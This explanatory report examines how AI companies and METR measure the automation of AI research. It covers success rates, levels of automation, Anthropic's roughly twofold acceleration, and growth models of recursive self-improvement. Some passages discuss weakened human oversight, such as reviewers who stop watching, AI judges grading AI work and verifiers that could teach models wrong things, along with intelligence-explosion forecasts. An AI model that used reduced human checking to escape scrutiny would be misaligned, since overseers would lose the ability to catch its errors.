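OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success for its September figures and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes may well be more common in open-ended research than in routine engineering, so excluding them could make the published rate reflect routine work more heavily.

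Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges each session, which passes if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's lower one, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how well defined they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take. In one open-ended task, Claude had to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. It traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

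### How often people step in

A task can count as a success even if the agent had a lot of human help. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that rate, agents that completed 60% of such tasks would have completed fewer than 30% without intervention.

Counting interventions gives a one-line clarification the same weight as a correction that changes the whole approach. The count can also fall because people have stopped watching closely. Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks, most likely because Claude has improved. To check whether people are still watching closely, a company could have someone inspect a random sample of the sessions in which nobody intervened.

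### Six phases of research

An overall figure can hide which parts of the work AI is doing. OpenAI therefore sorted its agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI, which took inspiration from O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying occupations. It divides AI research and development into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
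3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, evaluations and hardware, and serve models to users.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside research.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, though high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

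OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. This makes planning look smaller than it is, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while carrying one out can take thousands of lines of code. A human research director's planning might also look small by this measure. A fairer test would count how many important decisions began with an agent's suggestion.

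In OpenAI's interviews, researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

### Scores on research benchmarks

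Outside groups can test models without relying on a company's records. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

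OpenAI's figures look very different. Its agents completed fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The difference between checkable tasks and researchers' real requests may explain much of the gap. Real requests often depend on unfamiliar internal code or on a goal that the request doesn't fully state. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that nobody knows how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, because companies run into problems when they fit AI into real work. It also notes that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and that few cover generating research ideas or choosing between them.

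Benchmarks also can't measure further progress in research once models score near the maximum. In CORE-Bench, models must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

METR has begun to test models on work that is harder to check. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters more here because designing an evaluation means deciding how to check a model's work, and a model can have a 27-hour time horizon without being able to design good evaluations.

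### Levels of automation

Some companies and researchers have tried to rate how automated AI research is, using scales like the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Epoch AI's scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. The levels in between progress from assistance through collaboration to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

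The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data or software pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This fits AL4, because Claude did most of the work and a person made the final decision. But the level would be the same if the engineer approved every such request without reading it, and regardless of whether Claude or a person wrote the test. Recording who set the goal, did the work, wrote the check and accepted the result would reveal more about the risk.

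Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) applies Epoch AI's scale to the whole company. Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI research and development in August was at AL4, where Claude leads the work, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that more than 90% of the work was collaborative or above and none was fully autonomous, so at least 64% was collaborative but not led by Claude.

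To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level of automation.

Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, so the result depends on whether someone counts the hours before or after Claude starts leading a task. Suppose a job takes 10 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week, but only 1 hour once Claude leads it. Claude then leads 25% of the researcher's work by the old hours, but about 3% (1 hour in 31) by the new ones.

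The scale's steps can also exaggerate a change. If Claude was already just short of AL4 on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have brought them all to AL4 by August. The rise from under 1% to 26% is still striking, but it doesn't measure how much more useful Claude became.

OpenAI uses milestones instead. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also has an RSI index, but hasn't published the formula. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score means that agents are making better research decisions or just writing more code.

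### Questions to ask of any figure

Four questions help in judging a claim that a company has automated its research. The table answers them for some of the main figures.

| Figure | Who chose the tasks? | Who judged success? | What does it leave out? | Who wrote the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September success rates | Researchers, by choosing what to delegate | An AI classifier | Unclear outcomes and work nobody delegated | OpenAI |
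| Claude's 76% on open-ended problems | Anthropic's staff, by choosing what to ask | A Claude model | Mistakes that the judge and the user both missed | Anthropic |
| Claude's 26% of research led | Anthropic, from its own records | A Claude model assigned the level | Work that left no record, and whether the results were good | Epoch AI designed the levels, Anthropic the procedure |
| METR's time horizon | METR | METR's scoring | Most work that depends on a company's own systems | METR |

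Whoever writes the standard for success decides what success means, even if the person or model judging it applies that standard faithfully. Gear Live (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's intern milestone, for which OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded itself. The "well-defined" tasks in the definition leave out much of the difficult work of research, and the phrase "under human direction" allows any amount of help.

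Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough, and that some are more informative together. For example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while its AI-written work contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how often errors get past human review. Data on missed errors would be especially useful for judging figures on AI-written code. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, it found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release and missed the rest.

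Outsiders could check many of these figures if they had access to the underlying records. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to withhold, but readers can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

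## What partial automation does to the speed of progress

AI can do most of a research group's work without making its research much faster, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, which showed how little a faster kernel can save on a whole training run, also applies to people's time. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $k$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

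$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}.$$

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest doesn't change, $S$ is $1/(0.2 + 0.08)$, or about 3.6. A job that took 100 hours now takes 28, and people spend 20 of those on the part that AI didn't speed up. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, $S$ would rise only to 5. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.3.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. But researchers do more of whatever automation has made easier, such as trying several versions of an idea when they would once have tried only one. The formula can therefore understate the gain.

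### When chips are the limit

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The speed-up in finding better methods is then roughly the square root of the speed-up in labour, so a 3.6-fold speed-up in labour makes research about 1.9 times as fast.

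Better methods are only part of progress, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Suppose each source normally supplies half of a company's progress. If research on methods goes 1.9 times as fast and computing power grows at its usual rate, the overall pace rises by a factor of

$$0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \approx 1.4.$$

So making 80% of the researchers' work ten times faster speeds up progress by less than half.

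The result could be worse if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing and the chips are already always busy, because faster researchers would only make the queue of experiments longer. It could also be better, because researchers with more time can find bugs before a run starts, stop bad runs early and design smaller experiments. If AI saved as much computing across all of a company's research as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the company would in effect have 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. A company that is short of chips may therefore gain more from skill in choosing experiments than from faster coding.

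### Bottlenecks that companies and researchers report

At Anthropic, engineers now mostly direct and review code that Claude writes, and human review has become a bottleneck. Suppose a change used to take four hours to write and one hour to review. If writing takes no time, an engineer can finish five times as many changes. If reviewing unfamiliar code takes two hours, the engineer can finish only 2.5 times as many. A company can remove this limit by having AI do the reviewing, but it then has to accept the bugs that AI reviewers miss.

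*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The possible limit on progress they named most often was computing power, mentioned by 11 of them, while five named data. Some thought companies could solve the computing shortage by building more data centres, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Companies also have to divide their chips between research and paying customers. One interviewee guessed that \$100,000 of computing might replace \$1 million of researchers' salaries, which would give companies a strong reason to favour research.

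Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. If they are right, making ideas easier to generate could even add to the work of the people who choose between them.

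OpenAI expects its overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its use of agents because research has many potential bottlenecks. Companies can also slow the work deliberately. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused RL training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold so its safety measures could catch up, as 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

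### When progress speeds itself up

A one-time gain in research speed lets a company progress faster, but its pace does not keep rising. Progress speeds itself up only if each improvement raises research output by more than the added difficulty of the next improvement.

Forecasters usually express this condition with a model from the economics of growth. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $R$ the amount of research effort. The rate of progress is

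$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ says how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ says how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^\beta$ times as long as the last. AI companies have so far made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips.

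Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. Research output rises by a factor of $2^\lambda$ with each doubling, while the next doubling becomes $2^\beta$ times as hard. Progress therefore speeds up if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

The value of $r$ is very uncertain. In a 2025 model of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a middle value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much $r$ matters if $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

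| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% longer | 128 years |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | Six weeks |
| 3.6 | 26% shorter | Four and a half days |

Software can't become more efficient forever, so even a process with a high $r$ eventually slows down. The estimates vary widely, partly because research staff and computing power have grown together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

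The condition is harder to meet if the number of chips is fixed. In Cotra's model, doubling the labour raises research output by 41%, so progress speeds itself up only if each doubling of efficiency makes the next one less than 41% harder.

Partial automation makes the condition much harder still to meet. In the earlier example, AI does 80% of the group's work ten times faster. If the next model does the same 80% twenty times faster, the group's labour speed-up rises from 3.6 to 4.2, or by 17%. With a fixed number of chips, research output rises by about 8%. The next improvement would therefore have to be less than 8% harder to find, which seems unlikely. The loop is much more likely to meet the condition if each new model also takes over tasks that people still do.

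Kernel writing probably can't meet the condition by itself, because no kernel can beat the chip's theoretical limit and each kernel accounts for only part of the running time. Tuning training code has a similar problem once people have removed the obvious waste, as the 2.8% gain on the NanoGPT speedrun suggests. Better environments and verifiers are more promising, since they can make a model better at research, including building the next environments. But faulty environments or verifiers could teach the model the wrong things.

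AI that could also choose experiments and judge the results would have the best chance of speeding up progress, because it would need little human time and get more from each chip. Whether training can produce such judgement is still disputed. In Weco's ignition test, the most direct test of a self-improvement loop so far, a rewritten agent improved other agents about as well as the original did.

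### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

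METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

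METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. If Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's share of it is 0.72. The added help from AI would then account for about 38% of current progress, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, before AI became the main cause. AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The acceleration seems to come mainly from people working with AI.

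The evidence Anthropic redacted includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind this finding is missing, so outsiders have to take it on trust. That gap matters most for forecasts, because a company can double its pace without speeding up any further.

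### How much faster the researchers must be

Because labour is only one input to progress, a doubling of Anthropic's pace implies that its researchers have sped up by much more. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, works backwards from the doubling. If better methods normally supply a share $s$ of progress and computing power keeps growing as before, research on methods has to speed up by a factor of $m$, where

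$$s\,m + (1-s) = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

This gives 3 if methods supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Squaring these numbers gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the current figure may be about 10. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12, compared with a median of 4 in the March poll.

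The estimated labour speed-up depends heavily on METR's uncertain inputs. If the overall speed-up is 1.9 and AI supplies 80% of the acceleration, the same formula gives a labour speed-up of about 4 to 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the overall speed-up is only 1.4, which was METR's figure when it included models from all developers, the formula gives 2 to 3. Staff reports of a speed-up of 12 give some support to Cotra's higher number, though they may be too high.

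Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of 2. It sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

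METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it has already met it. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they can't settle whether the company is above or below 2.

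### Objections to the assessment

Brinsa's main complaint is about the redactions. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic and depends on companies for access. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. These facts make a second assessment by another group more valuable, though they don't show that the conclusion is wrong.

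The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers weakens the result, but it has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

The case for acceleration also depends heavily on models that only Anthropic can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that the internal models make that reading much less plausible and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also surprised some experts, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

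Another objection is that AECI measures success on tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train for. In Epoch AI's study of earlier progress, the one measure that didn't speed up puts models in an unusual setting that recent RL training hasn't focused on. Likewise, benchmark scores at Anthropic could be rising faster than models' ability to do research work that is hard to score. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data for that measure from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes recent progress harder to measure in either direction.

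Critics can also accept that progress accelerated but doubt that automation caused it. Epoch AI found that progress on its other three measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, so a new training method can change the pace without AI doing much of the research. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival can't by itself explain a change after October 2025. Better methods for training them might explain part of that change.

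Before METR's assessment, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI probably hadn't made researchers productive enough to explain the jump to Mythos Preview. He cites a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers in which only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. METR's case that AI has since become the main cause rests largely on redacted evidence, so critics can do little to test it.

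### Forecasts and who holds them

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the goal without full automation. The company adds that rapid RSI isn't necessarily something it should pursue. A supervised system would still give OpenAI much more research labour, but the effect on progress would depend on chips and on how much supervision the system needs.

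Others expect larger effects sooner. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from Todd, who extends Anthropic's automation figures to project that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. The estimate assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones, but companies have probably automated the easier tasks first. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. That extrapolation holds only if $r > 1$ in practice, which one year of faster progress can't establish.

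Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers before most of this evidence existed. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

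Company researchers attributed their view to having seen AI overcome one supposed barrier after another. Sceptics answered that companies have an incentive to impress investors, and academics described a culture in which taking an intelligence explosion seriously can harm a career. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many participants through personal contacts, so the numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe.

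Some milestones interviewees named are now close. One interviewee suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which is roughly what Cotra estimates for Anthropic. Another suggested a time horizon of 40 hours. The best public models have reached 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, and at the current rate of doubling they would reach 40 in about two months. Neither milestone would show that AI can choose good research problems.

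Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves. If they do, outsiders may be late to notice an acceleration, as they were with Anthropic's internal models.

The experts at the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about which of four patterns automation will follow:

- In an explosion, AI takes over more and more of the work, and research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive.
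- In a fizzle, AI also takes over the work, but new ideas get harder to find so quickly that progress levels off.
- In the Amdahl's law pattern, AI never learns to do some essential tasks, and people doing them set the pace.
- In an expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they stay central even if research moves fast.

In the growth model, an explosion requires $r$ above 1, and $r$ below 1 leads to a fizzle. In the other two patterns, AI's share of the work never reaches 100%.

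METR's result fits the early part of any of the four patterns, because even Amdahl's law allows a large speed-up before the remaining human work limits progress. Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute. People who expect fast progress can blame a model's failures on poor software tools that will soon be fixed, and people who expect slow progress can say that each newly automated task was unusually easy to specify and check. A better test would be to name in advance the tasks that should be hardest for AI, then see whether people still do them a year later.

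The workshop's participants also disagreed about whether an AI able to do AI research would quickly master other fields. Some thought it would. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in laboratories and factories. In that case, AI companies could automate their own research well before the effects reached the rest of the economy, and governments would have some time to respond.
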